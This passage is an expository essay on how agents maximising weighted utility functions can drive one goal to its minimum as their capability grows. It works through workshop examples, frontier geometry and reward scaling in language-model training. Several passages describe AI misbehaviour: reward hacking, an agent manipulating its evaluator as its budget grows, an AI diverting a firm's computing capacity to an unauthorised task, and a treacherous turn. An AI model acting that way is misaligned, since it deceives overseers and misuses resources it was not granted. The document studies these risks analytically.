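# Min-maxing in weighted utility functions: how a more capable optimiser can sacrifice one goal for another

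## Weighted goals and what it means to min-max them

Many decisions involve competing goals. The people who run a reservoir want to generate electricity, give farmers water in the dry season and keep the lake from flooding the towns on its shore, but keeping the lake full for the farmers makes flooding more likely. A computer program that controls the dam gates has to be told how much of one goal is worth how much of another. A common way to do this is to score each goal separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. The program then looks for the choice with the highest total. Min-maxing happens when that choice leaves some goal at or near its minimum, because the time or material that goal needs would add more to the total if used for other goals.

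The term "min-maxing" comes from role-playing games, in which a player builds a character by dividing a limited pool of points among several abilities. Geeks are Sexy's *Board Game Terms* (2017) explains it as choosing the minimum in some categories to get the maximum in others. PSU Vanguard, a student newspaper, describes a typical case from Dungeons & Dragons, in which a player puts every available point into a wizard's Intelligence and cuts everything else as low as the rules allow. The player may have no objection to a strong wizard, but the points are more useful in Intelligence than in Strength.

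*Minimax* is an older term with a different meaning. Dictionary.com traces it to the 1940s and gives 2005–10 as the first record of the verb *min-max*. It defines *minimax* as a strategy in game theory that makes a player's largest possible loss as small as possible. A min-maxer instead accepts a very low score on one goal to raise the total.

### Utility functions, terms and weights

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its *utility function* gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the function is a sum of separate goals, each goal is called a *term*, and the fixed number that multiplies it is its *weight*. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an engineer might build such a sum for the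 reservoir, with a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power generated at each step and a deduction for each step in which the farmers go short of water.

Language models can also be trained on weighted goals. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to answer mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and scored each answer 0 or 1 on each goal. In one of their fixed-weight runs, accuracy had a weight of 0.5 and the other two goals had 0.25 each. A correct answer that was long and muddled therefore scored 0.5 overall, the same as a wrong answer that was short and clear. In another run, accuracy had a weight of 0.25 and the other two had 0.375 each, so the correct answer scored 0.25 and the wrong one scored 0.75. Accuracy had a positive weight in both runs, but an answer could make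 up for being wrong by being short and clear.

### A workshop with 100 hours

A small invented case shows the mechanism with nothing else in the way. An agent runs a workshop for 100 hours. In each hour it can either make one item or carry out one safety inspection of the machines, and its utility function has two terms:

utility = 2 × (items made) + 1 × (inspections done)

At the start the workshop has raw material for only 60 items.

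The agent's *feasible set* contains every outcome it can bring about. Here that means any combination of up to 60 items and any number of inspections, as long as the two total no more than 100. Fifty items and 30 inspections are feasible, even though that plan leaves 20 hours idle, but any plan with 70 items is not.

Some feasible outcomes are wasteful, like the one with the idle hours. The rest form the *trade-off frontier*, the feasible outcomes in which the agent cannot raise one term without lowering another. Researchers usually call it the Pareto frontier. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to trucks, with safety, time and energy as the goals. On that frontier, a truck can save time only by using more energy or running more risk. In the workshop, the frontier runs from no items and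 100 inspections to 60 items and 40 inspections, and each additional item means one fewer inspection.

Moving an hour from inspection to production loses 1 unit of utility and gains 2, so the agent maximises utility by moving hours until the material runs out. It ends with 60 items, 40 inspections and a utility of 160, which a visitor would probably consider a sensible balance.

Now suppose the agent learns to order its own material. Its utility function is unchanged, and moving an hour from inspection to production still gains more than it loses, but a shortage of material no longer stops the agent at 60. It makes 100 items, inspects nothing and reaches a utility of 200.

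### The claim in three parts

The argument about min-maxing generalises from cases like this one, and it has three parts:

1. An agent that maximises a weighted sum may drive one term to almost nothing, even if that term has a positive weight.
2. A gain in capability can bring this about while every weight stays the same.
3. To somebody who sees only the agent's behaviour, the result resembles a change of values.

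The opening claim includes "may" because a weighted sum does not always have its maximum at an extreme. Whether it does depends on the shapes of the terms and the feasible set.

*Capability* covers both the size of the agent's feasible set and how well the agent finds the best outcome in that set. Ordering material enlarges the set. If the material had already been in a back room and the agent had only now thought to look there, the agent would have improved its search instead, with the same effect on the inspections.

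Writers on AI safety have worried about a similar problem for years. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing its work well. Once it is stronger, it can produce more smiles in other ways, such as giving people heroin or stretching their mouths with steel fingers. As the entry puts it, "the same decision system produced a new problem in the new context." This AI has only one goal, so it doesn't trade one goal for another as the workshop agent does with its two. But the behaviour changes for the same reason in both cases, because the agent has more options and still ranks them by the same rule.

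The 40 inspections the visitor saw last month did not measure how much the agent cared about safety. Seeing none now may look like a change of values, but it does not show that the agent has stopped caring. The table shows what the agent does under different weights on an inspection, with the weight on an item held at 2.

| Weight on an inspection | Material for 60 items | Unlimited material |
|---|---|---|
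| 0 | 60 items; the other 40 hours make no difference to the total | 100 items, 0 inspections |
| 0.01 | 60 items, 40 inspections | 100 items, 0 inspections |
| 1 | 60 items, 40 inspections | 100 items, 0 inspections |
| 1.9 | 60 items, 40 inspections | 100 items, 0 inspections |
| 3 | 0 items, 100 inspections | 0 items, 100 inspections |

An agent that values an inspection nearly as much as an item behaves just like one that values it at a two-hundredth of an item, before and after the change. The visitor measured the supply of raw material. Engineers face the same gap between weights and results when they choose weights to get a result. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power may not double a plant's power output, since outcomes need not move in proportion to weights. In the workshop with limited material, doubling the weight on items from 2 to 4 changes nothing.

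The workshop agent has not hidden anything. Anyone who had read its utility function on the first day could have worked out what it would do with more material. Arbital treats an AI that deliberately behaves well until nobody can stop it as a separate case, which it calls a treacherous turn.

### What the designer wanted and what the agent got

The person who wrote the workshop agent's utility function may want things that the function leaves out or weights wrongly. *True utility* includes everything that the designer, or whoever the agent works for, cares about. A *proxy* is the simpler objective that the agent is given. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the difference with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to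 measure and well-being is extremely hard, so they put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and leave the other two out.

Min-maxing can happen without a gap of this kind. If the workshop's owner really does think that one item is worth two inspections, however few inspections there are, then 100 items and no inspections is the right answer, and the owner has no reason to be surprised by it. But most owners think the one inspection that finds a loose blade guard matters far more than the fortieth look at the same machines. Such an owner has given the agent a proxy that was harmless only while material was short.

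In a well-known 2014 comment on Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described what can happen to goals that are missing from the objective altogether. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, fewer than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. As in the workshop, the reason is that leaving a variable at a moderate value usually ties up time, space, money or something else that could raise the score. If the machines make more items when they run hot and foul the air, and the objective does not include air quality, they will run hot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of this for a formal model.

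Russell qualified his remark with "often", and Stuart Armstrong asks in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* when it holds. He imagines an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. These include conventional production (10 widgets), efficient production (15), dominating the world's widget industry (10,000) and taking over the world (10^60). An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will find taking over the world attractive, while one that has to make exactly 15 would seem to have no reason to do anything drastic.

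Armstrong thinks it still has one. Let v be the number of widgets and let the utility be −(v − 15)², which is highest when v is 15. In a world with accidents v is uncertain, and the expected utility splits into two parts:

expected utility = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Ordinary good work is enough to handle the average. The variance comes from breakdowns and late deliveries, and the AI gains by pushing it towards zero, which is itself an extreme value. Armstrong suggests that the AI could do this by building spare capacity, then controlling suppliers, then removing people who might interfere. The algebra is right, but the later steps also require an agent that can take them and an objective that does not penalise them. A workshop agent that can only schedule its own hours would, at most, keep some spare parts.

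With unlimited material, the agent does no inspections whether their weight is zero or merely small. The two cases differ in how many inspections it will give up for more items. At a weight of 0.01 an item is worth 200 inspections, so the agent will give up 199 inspections to get one more item but not 201. At a weight of zero it will give up any number for any gain, however slight. The difference also shows when material is short. With a weight of 0.01 the agent spends its 40 spare hours inspecting, because it has nothing better to do with them. With a weight of zero it has no reason to inspect, and it would have a reason not to if inspections used any raw material. A small weight therefore protects a goal wherever protecting it takes little enough from the agent's other goals. Russell's remark is about variables without this protection, so it does not carry over unchanged to goals that the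 agent values a little.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people make it the target. If the owner starts paying for each inspection, the number of inspections soon becomes a poor guide to whether the machines are safe. Min-maxing can happen even when every measure is good.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend, through a loophole in how the reward is specified. A workshop agent that signed 100 inspection forms without looking at a machine would be reward hacking, but the agent that makes 100 sound items and honestly reports no inspections has used no loophole.

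Arbital's *Edge instantiation* uses that name for cases in which the highest-scoring way to meet a goal is one that people would find bizarre. Its main example is again an AI that should make people smile. The AI fills the universe with molecular smiley faces, because it can make the most faces by making them as small as possible. The workshop equivalent would be spending 100 hours making items the size of a pinhead. Russell's remark explains this outcome too, since the size of a smile is a variable that the objective does not mention. Min-maxing differs from edge instantiation in that it concerns which goal gets the resources, so it can happen even when the workshop's 100 items are all ordinary.

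## When the highest total is found at an extreme

Suppose the workshop has unlimited material and better machines, so that the agent can make 2 items in an hour, while an inspection still takes the full hour. The owner has also changed the weights, to 1 for an item and 3 for an inspection:

utility = 1 × (items made) + 3 × (inspections done)

An hour of production adds 2 to the total and an hour of inspection adds 3. The agent therefore inspects for all 100 hours and reaches 300. Producing for all 100 hours would have given 200, and any split between the two gives a total in between. An even split, for example, would produce 100 items and 50 inspections, for a total of 250.

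In economics, a *corner solution* is a best outcome in which at least one goal gets the least it can. The agent reaches one because its trade-off frontier is a straight line. Every hour moved from production to inspection means 2 fewer items and 1 more inspection, however many hours have already been moved, so if moving one hour raises the total, moving all of them raises it most. The weights only determine which extreme has the higher total. The agent spends all its time on inspection if an inspection has a weight of 2.01, and none if the weight is 1.99.

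At exactly 2, every split gives a total of 200, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts such ties as a weakness of weighted sums, because the weights don't determine which split the agent picks. An owner who wants a dependable even split can't get it by adjusting the weights.

Straight limits do not always lead to a corner solution, though. When the workshop had material for only 60 items, the frontier ended at 60 items and 40 inspections, and the agent chose that point. With straight limits and a weighted sum, some point where two limits meet is always among the best outcomes, but it may still leave every goal with a fair amount.

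The same geometry appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the expected reward is a linear function over that solid. The solid's corners are policies that never randomise, so at least one such policy is always among the best.

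### When the frontier bends

An agent might have only three outcomes to choose from, scoring (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on its two goals. Neither of the other two outcomes beats (4, 4) on both goals, but no choice of positive weights will select it. If the weights are a and b, the two extremes have totals of 10a and 10b, which average 5a + 5b. The middle outcome's total is 4a + 4b, which is below that average, so at least one extreme must beat it.

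An outcome like (4, 4) is usually called *unsupported* (*ParetoChat*, 2026). Engineers miss such outcomes when they try to map a whole frontier by solving the same problem repeatedly with different weights. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why this method reaches every part of the frontier only when the frontier is convex. That condition applies to minimising costs. For an agent that maximises, the frontier must bow outward, away from zero.

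If we plot the outcomes with one goal on each axis, all those with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and lines further out have higher totals. Maximising the total amounts to sliding the line outward as far as it can go while still touching the feasible set. The line can stop where the set's edge bulges outward, but it can't stop inside a dent, whatever the weights, because changing them only tilts the line.

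*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on where to put material in a structure, states that if all the weights are positive, whatever the weighted sum selects is on the frontier. It adds that the converse, that every frontier outcome can be selected by some set of weights, needs the convexity condition, which many engineering problems fail to meet. When a two-goal frontier bows inward along its whole length, the weighted sum can select only the two ends. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore describes weighted sums as problematic when the shape of the frontier is not known in advance.

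If the middle outcome is (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), the frontier bows outward. With equal weights, the middle has a total of 12, against 10 at either end, and its total stays the highest as long as neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other.

When the frontier bows smoothly outward, any positive weights give a mixture of the two goals, but the mixture can be very lopsided. Suppose the frontier is a quarter of a circle with a radius of 10. Equal weights give each goal about 7.1. Weights of 3 to 1 give 9.5 and 3.2, and weights of 9 to 1 give 9.9 and 1.1, which leaves the less favoured goal close to its minimum. Das and Dennis also explained why evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced outcomes. The weights determine the slope of the frontier at the chosen point, so on a nearly straight stretch a slight change of weights moves the outcome a long way.

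An agent that can randomise can reach more average outcomes. By tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it gets an average of 5 on each goal, which beats (4, 4) on both. Qiu and colleagues show that when an agent may randomise, the set of averages it can reach is convex, and for every outcome on the frontier there are weights that select it. They also give an example in which an agent may not randomise and no weights select some of the frontier outcomes. Randomising does not make (4, 4) any more attractive, however. It only adds gambles with better averages, and in any single run one goal still gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

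### When each extra unit is worth less

A utility function can also select the middle outcome if its terms have *diminishing returns*, which means that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Suppose the agent adds the square roots of its two scores:

utility = √(first score) + √(second score)

The first unit of either goal is now worth 1 and the tenth only 0.16. The outcome (4, 4) has a utility of 2 + 2 = 4, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) have about 3.16 each, so the agent chooses (4, 4). It would keep doing so until one weight was more than about 1.7 times the other. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) points to similar results relating a function's curvature to the frontier outcomes it can select.

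The next table compares the two extremes with three possible middle outcomes, using equal weights. The last column uses squares, so each further unit is worth more than the one before.

| Outcome | Sum of scores | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 10 | 3.16 | 100 |
| (4, 4), inward bow | 8 | 4.00 | 32 |
| (5, 5), straight | 10 | 4.47 | 50 |
| (6, 6), outward bow | 12 | 4.90 | 72 |

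In general, linear terms lead to extremes on a straight or inward-bowed frontier, while an outward bow or diminishing returns lead to mixtures. But if the terms are squared, the extremes have higher totals than even (6, 6). An extreme can also have the highest total under diminishing returns if the frontier bows inward far enough. At (2, 2), for example, the square roots add up to only 2.83, so the agent goes back to an extreme.

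In the workshop, the agent divides its time between production and inspection if its utility function uses square roots. Suppose it maximises √(items) + 3 × √(inspections) and can still make 2 items or carry out 1 inspection an hour. Its best plan is about 18 hours of production and 82 hours of inspection, which gives 36 items, 82 inspections and a utility of about 33.2. Inspecting for all 100 hours would give a utility of 30.

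Diminishing returns do not always protect a goal in this way. When the frontier has no dents and no term has increasing returns, a corner solution is best if the first hour spent on the neglected goal would add less than the last hour spent on the favoured one. With square roots, the first small amount is always worth having, because the curve is vertical at zero. But suppose items add a steady 2 an hour, while the first hour of inspections adds 1.5 and each later hour adds less. The agent then does no inspections, even though they have diminishing returns.

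### Armstrong's robot

Extreme outcomes look like mistakes to most people. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that some of them are perfectly good choices, and that our unease about the others tells us something about our own values. (By "Goodharting" he means pushing a possibly wrong objective to an extreme.)

His main example is a robot on a track of three squares, with L at the left end and R at the right. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. The robot doesn't know which of two reward functions is correct, and it can't learn more about them. The first gives 1 for each turn spent on L, and the second gives 1 for each turn on R. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second.

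The probabilities work as weights. A turn on L has an expected reward of 0.501, a turn on R has 0.499 and a turn in the middle has nothing, so the best policy is to go to L and stay there. The expected reward for 100 turns on L is 50.1. An even split between L and R would give 50.0 if the robot could jump between them without losing any turns in the middle. Compared with that split, the robot gives up every turn on R for an expected gain of 0.1.

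Armstrong then asks how an agent that wanted only turns on R would have judged this policy beforehand. The agent knows that the robot will be unsure between R and some rival, and that R is equally likely to be the more or the less probable of the two. If the robot commits to the more probable square, R has an even chance of getting all 100 turns, for an expected total of 50. If the robot divides its time fairly, it loses at least one turn crossing the middle, so R's expected total is at most 49.5. The agent would therefore choose the extreme policy, as would one that wanted only turns on L. The agent that wants R has grounds to object only once it learns that R is less probable.

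The argument depends on all of its assumptions. Without the wasted turn, committing and dividing would be equally good in expectation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that the argument also assumes the robot cannot learn which reward function is right. A robot that could learn would usually do better to investigate first.

The extreme result also depends on linear rewards. Armstrong changes the rewards so that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log(n) + 1) instead of 1. He also adds a chance that the experiment will end at each turn, so that the robot has a best policy. He describes these returns as almost linear, especially for large n. Yet for any two nonzero probabilities, the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often if the experiment goes on long enough. As the robot stays on L, everything it could still earn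 there shrinks towards zero, while the next turn on R keeps its value, so moving to R eventually becomes worthwhile.

However, the robot can take a very long time to leave L. Suppose that crossing takes no time and the logarithm is the natural one. At 50.1%, the robot leaves L after two turns. At 90%, it stays for nearly 3,000 turns before trying R, and at 99%, for more than 10^42. If the experiment has a 1% chance of ending at each turn, it will almost certainly end before the robot leaves L at 90%. Mild diminishing returns ensure that the robot would eventually leave L, but a goal with a small weight may in practice get nothing.

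Armstrong concludes that people fear extreme outcomes partly because they implicitly know that their values are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with the normal amount of both. A universe without humans or anything like them is a failure, not merely the zero point on a scale. He expects that if two small changes to the world cancel out in value, making each a million times larger would typically leave the world much worse.

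This is a plausible account of the fear, but a person could fear extremes for other reasons. Armstrong notes, for example, that the right reward function may be missing from the list, or that the agent may give it too low a probability because it is complicated. Unease about an extreme is therefore good evidence that the stated objective lacks something, but weaker evidence that it lacks diminishing returns.

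A later essay, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, distinguishes things that may be worth a roughly constant amount per unit from things that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds. Losing a necessary thing ruins everything else, and an agent that treats it as one more linear good may trade it away. According to the essay, this mistake does far more damage than getting a constant factor wrong. That seems right for necessities, but in the workshop, where both terms are linear, changing a constant from 2.01 to 1.99 was enough to end all inspections.

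Armstrong's last examples vary the shape of the frontier. In the first, he adds two squares. One gives 0.7 a turn under the first reward function and 0.5 under the second, and the other gives the reverse. The robot goes to the square that favours the first function, where it now expects 0.60 a turn instead of 0.501, and it does fairly well on both goals. In the second example, the new squares give 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other. The robot again goes to the square that favours the first function, for an expected 0.70 a turn, but it does worse on the second goal than if it had ignored that goal.

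Armstrong originally explained the difference by calling the second case negative-sum. An anonymous commenter objected that its payoffs total 1.4, more than the 1.2 in the first case, and Armstrong agreed and corrected the post. The commenter then attributed the difference to the shape of the frontier. An agent needs strong beliefs to choose an extreme where the frontier bows outward, but only moderate ones where it is straight or bows inward. In the first version, the robot would have to be more than 62.5% sure of the first function before it went back to L, compared with more than 50% on the original track. The commenter added that real frontiers often have stretches of both kinds, and that the outward-bowed stretches usually keep a policy from serving one goal alone.

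### Units as hidden weights

The robot's two rewards were on the same scale, but most goals come in different units, and multiplying a term by a number has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that number. Suppose the workshop's log starts to count two inspections as one "round", and nobody changes the weight of 3. An inspection is now worth 1.5, an hour of inspection adds less than an hour of production, and the agent switches all 100 hours to items. (Adding a constant to a term makes no difference, since it raises every outcome's total equally.)

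The commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point about beliefs. If R₁ and R₂ are two reward functions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, S₁ and S₂ are their original scales and P₁ and P₂ are their probabilities, the agent maximises

P₁ × S₁ × R₁ + P₂ × S₂ × R₂

Only the products P₁S₁ and P₂S₂ matter. A reward function with a probability of 1% and a scale of 100 counts for as much as one with a probability of 100% and a scale of 1. Armstrong therefore recommends putting all the reward functions on a common scale first, although he thinks every standard way of doing so introduces some distortion.

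Scaling each term by its range puts the terms on a common scale, but it does not settle how much each term should matter. The workshop can make at most 200 items or do at most 100 inspections. If each term runs from 0 to 1 over its range, an hour of either activity adds 0.01, so with equal weights the agent is indifferent between all ways of splitting its time. The scale also changes whenever the agent's capabilities change.

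Hidden weights have already caused problems in training language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has a model write several answers to the same prompt and adds up the rewards for each. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals, a measure of their spread. The resulting training signal makes above-average answers more likely. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reward with a wide spread dominates this signal. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are about 0.20 and 0.98, even though nobody chose to favour the second.

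One experiment tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the published example, the trained model wrote a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese one, and it scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model rated the trained model's translations above the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

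Ichihara and colleagues then divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. This gave the two rewards roughly equal influence on the signal, and the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. Besides the difference in scale, the readability score was a poor measure of readable Japanese because it gave high marks to English. The Chinese version of the experiment helps separate the two problems. After ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. Rescaling the rewards cut this to 5.6%, while ordinary GRPO with a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut it to 1.2%.

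*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately before adding them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead addresses how scale affects the number GRPO divides by. In its example with three rewards, the one with the largest scale accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total, so it largely determines how strongly the whole group of answers affects the model. CorrGRPO changes the divisor but not the rewards' relative weights, so a reward with a wide spread can still decide which answer gets the highest total.

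Giving every reward the same spread is also a choice of weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence may be wrong when one goal should have priority, such as safety over style, or when one reward is less reliable than another. They suggest multiplying the normalised rewards by explicit weights, but somebody still has to choose those weights.

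## What a gain in capability does to each goal

Suppose the weights stay fixed and the agent becomes more capable. If it can still do everything it could do before, its best total cannot fall, because it can repeat its old plan. It has no reason to switch to another plan that was already available, since it would have chosen that plan before if the total were higher. So unless two plans tie, any change in its behaviour is a move to a plan it previously could not carry out or had not thought of.

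None of this protects a single goal. When a linear agent gives up some of goal B to get more of goal A, the exchange only has to satisfy

(weight of A × gain in A) ≥ (weight of B × loss in B)

When the workshop agent learned to order its own material, it lost 40 inspections worth 40 and gained 40 items worth 80.

Even the total can fall if the gain removes old options (the new machines may not run at the old speed), if other people respond to it (suppliers may raise their prices), or if the agent misjudges its new plans. Arbital generalises from its example of the AI that makes people smile. The policy the AI ranks highest leaves people better off than not running the AI would while the range of policies is narrow, but worse off once the range widens. The same pattern describes min-maxing if what people value is one of the terms in the AI's utility function and that term merely becomes very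 low.

How a gain in capability affects each goal depends on whether the agent gets more resources, gets better at pursuing one goal or finds new options.

### More resources

The square-root agent in the last section spent about 18 of its 100 hours on production and 82 on inspection. Suppose it gets 200 hours instead. Doubling the hours in any plan multiplies its utility by √2, so the best 200-hour plan is the best 100-hour plan doubled, with about 36 hours on production and 164 on inspection. The same argument works whenever every term is the same power of its quantity. This includes linear terms, so a linear agent that did no inspections in 100 hours still does none in 200.

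The goals grow apart if their terms have different shapes. Suppose the agent makes one item or does one inspection an hour and maximises

utility = (items made) + 10 × √(inspections done)

An hour of inspection is worth more than an hour of production until the agent has done 25 inspections. With 20 hours, it spends all of them on inspections. With 100 hours, it does 25 inspections and makes 75 items, and with 1,000 hours it still does 25 inspections but makes 975 items. The share of its time spent on inspections falls from 100% to 2.5%, although the number of inspections never falls. Whether 25 is enough depends on what the inspections are for. If a workshop with more output also has more machines that can injure somebody, each machine gets fewer inspections than before.

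In intermediate cases, a goal gets more time but a smaller share of it. An agent whose utility is the square root of its items plus the logarithm of its inspections does 18 inspections when it has 100 hours and 198 when it has 10,000. Inspections increase elevenfold, but their share of its time falls from 18% to 2%.

In all these examples, no goal does worse when the hours increase, and this holds more generally. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes an AI agent that divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. It maximises a weighted sum of the results, and effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. Suppose the budget grows and the agent responds by spending less on one dimension. It must then be spending more on some other dimension. The next unit of effort is now worth more than before on the first dimension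 and less than before on the second. At the old optimum, it was worth at least as much on the first as on the second, so it is now worth more on the first. The agent could therefore raise its total by moving some effort back, which means its new plan was not the best one.

The proof requires a resource that every goal can use, such as hours, whereas material is useful only for making items. Suppose an agent has 100 hours and can make one item or do one inspection in each. It maximises 2 × √(items) + √(inspections). With material for only 60 items, it makes 60 items and does 40 inspections. With unlimited material, it makes 80 items and does 20 inspections. The square roots keep inspections from falling to zero, but the number still halves. If the agent had received 20 extra hours instead of more material, it would have spent them all on inspections.

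The proof also requires that effort on one dimension does not change the value of effort on another. Wang and Huang suspect that very capable agents will break this condition. Their evaluator scores only some dimensions of quality, and the agent can manipulate the evaluation by spending effort on making its output harder to evaluate. With a small budget, the agent gains more from ordinary work, so it puts no effort into manipulation. As the budget grows, extra work gains it less and manipulation gains it more, so at some threshold it starts to manipulate, even though its objective has not changed. Wang and Huang call this a conjecture because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with the budget. They add that the people the agent works for might then be worse off with a more capable agent.

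A threshold of this kind doesn't require anything as elaborate as manipulation. Any activity whose first unit has a limited value can stay idle until the budget is large enough. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent values the firm's profit, and it also values a score from the unauthorised task equal to

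ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

where b is the capacity it diverts and ψ and b₀ are constants. The first unit it diverts adds ψ/b₀. An agent with little capacity diverts nothing if useful work is worth more than that at the margin. With more capacity, useful work has a lower marginal value, and the agent may begin to divert some.

In this model, extra capacity does not reduce useful work if prices and the level of risk stay fixed. But when all firms add capacity, they compete for the same workers and push up wages, making useful AI work less profitable. Diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everybody's output. The disaster cuts profits but not the agents' scores, so each agent has less reason to do useful work if it expects the others to divert. Pinter shows that the same capacity and objective can therefore lead to either low or high diversion. Pinter also asked frontier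 language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion. These estimates are informed guesses, so they mainly illustrate how Pinter's model behaves.

### Getting better at one goal

Return to the agent with 100 hours and equal weights. An inspection still takes an hour, but the agent now makes *a* items an hour. Whether the inspections suffer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, s, a number for how readily an agent swaps one good for another when their relative cost changes. In the standard family of utility functions with a constant elasticity, an agent that already has q units of a good values one more at

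q^(−1/s)

The terms are square roots, apart from a constant factor, when s = 2, and logarithms when s = 1. As s grows without limit, they become linear.

Let h be the hours the agent spends on items and k the hours it spends on inspections. It has made ah items, so another hour of production adds *a* items worth (ah)^(−1/s) each. Another hour of inspection adds k^(−1/s). At the best plan, neither hour is worth more than the other:

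a × (ah)^(−1/s) = k^(−1/s)

Raising both sides to the power −s gives a^(−s) × ah = k, and therefore

h / k = a^(s − 1)

Faster production yields more items per hour, but each item is worth less because the agent already has so many. If s is above 1, the extra items more than make up for their lower value, and the agent moves hours to production. If s is below 1, it moves hours to inspection. The table shows how many inspections the agent does.

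| Elasticity s | 1 item an hour | 9 items an hour | 99 items an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 75 | 91 |
| 1 (logarithms) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 (square roots) | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.000001 |

The sum of square roots rises from 14.1 to 31.6 and then to 100, while the inspections fall from 50 to 10 and then to 1. So diminishing returns protect a goal from a more capable agent only if they are steep enough to bring s down to 1 or less. At s = 1/2, both goals gain. At the highest speed, the agent spends only 9 of its 100 hours on items, but it makes about 904 of them, compared with 50 at the start.

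Economists know this result from the study of whole economies. *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) models an economy in which productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others. For two consumer-goods sectors, the ratio of employment in the slower-growing sector to employment in the faster one changes at a rate of (1 − s) times the difference between their productivity growth rates, which is the formula for h/k written in growth rates. If productivity grows by 3% a year in one sector and 1% in the other, and s is 0.5, employment grows 1 percentage point a year faster in the slower sector than in the faster one. If s is above 1, workers move to the faster sector instead.

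In the historical data that Ngai and Pissarides cite, workers in rich countries moved from agriculture to manufacturing and then to services. If productivity grew fastest in agriculture and slowest in services, this fits an elasticity below 1. It also fits William Baumol's "cost disease", in which a sector with stagnant productivity becomes more expensive and still attracts more labour. Further evidence is that the relative quantities people consume from each sector have changed much less than the relative amounts they spend. A rival explanation is that people want different things as they get richer, and both explanations may be partly right. The evidence suggests that people do not readily swap one broad category of goods for another, but it is no reason to expect the same of an AI, whose elasticity depends on the objective it has acquired. If that objective is linear in items and inspections,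 like the workshop's original one, the elasticity is infinite.

With unequal weights, the formula becomes

h / k = a^(s − 1) / w^s

where w is the weight on inspections divided by the weight on items. For square roots, a ninefold increase in production speed therefore moves the agent's hours exactly as much as cutting the weight on inspections to a third would. To keep the hours evenly split, the owner would have to triple that weight.

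With linear terms, the change is sudden. Suppose an item has a weight of 1 and an inspection a weight of 3, so an hour of production adds *a* to the total and an hour of inspection adds 3. The agent does 100 inspections while *a* is below 3 and none once *a* is above 3, even though raising *a* from 2.99 to 3.01 only increases the total from 300 to 301. Tests at every speed up to 2.99 would have shown no drop in inspections. Agents trained in simulations have also switched suddenly.

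If the elasticity is high but finite, inspections fall steeply as the agent gets faster, but not all at once. With the same weights and s = 10, the agent does 99 inspections at 2 items an hour, 75 at 3, 18 at 4 and 3 at 5. An outward-bowed frontier also makes the change gradual, even for a linear agent. With equal weights, stretching the quarter circle from the last section ninefold in the direction of one goal cuts the other from about 7.1 to 1.1, and stretching it 99-fold cuts it to 0.1. The other goal never quite reaches zero.

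### Substitution and income effects

A ninefold increase in speed cuts the time an item takes from an hour to a ninth of an hour. Economists would treat this as a fall in price, which affects a buyer in two ways. The *substitution effect* is the shift towards the cheaper good that would occur even if the buyer ended up no better off. The *income effect* is the change that comes from being able to buy more overall.

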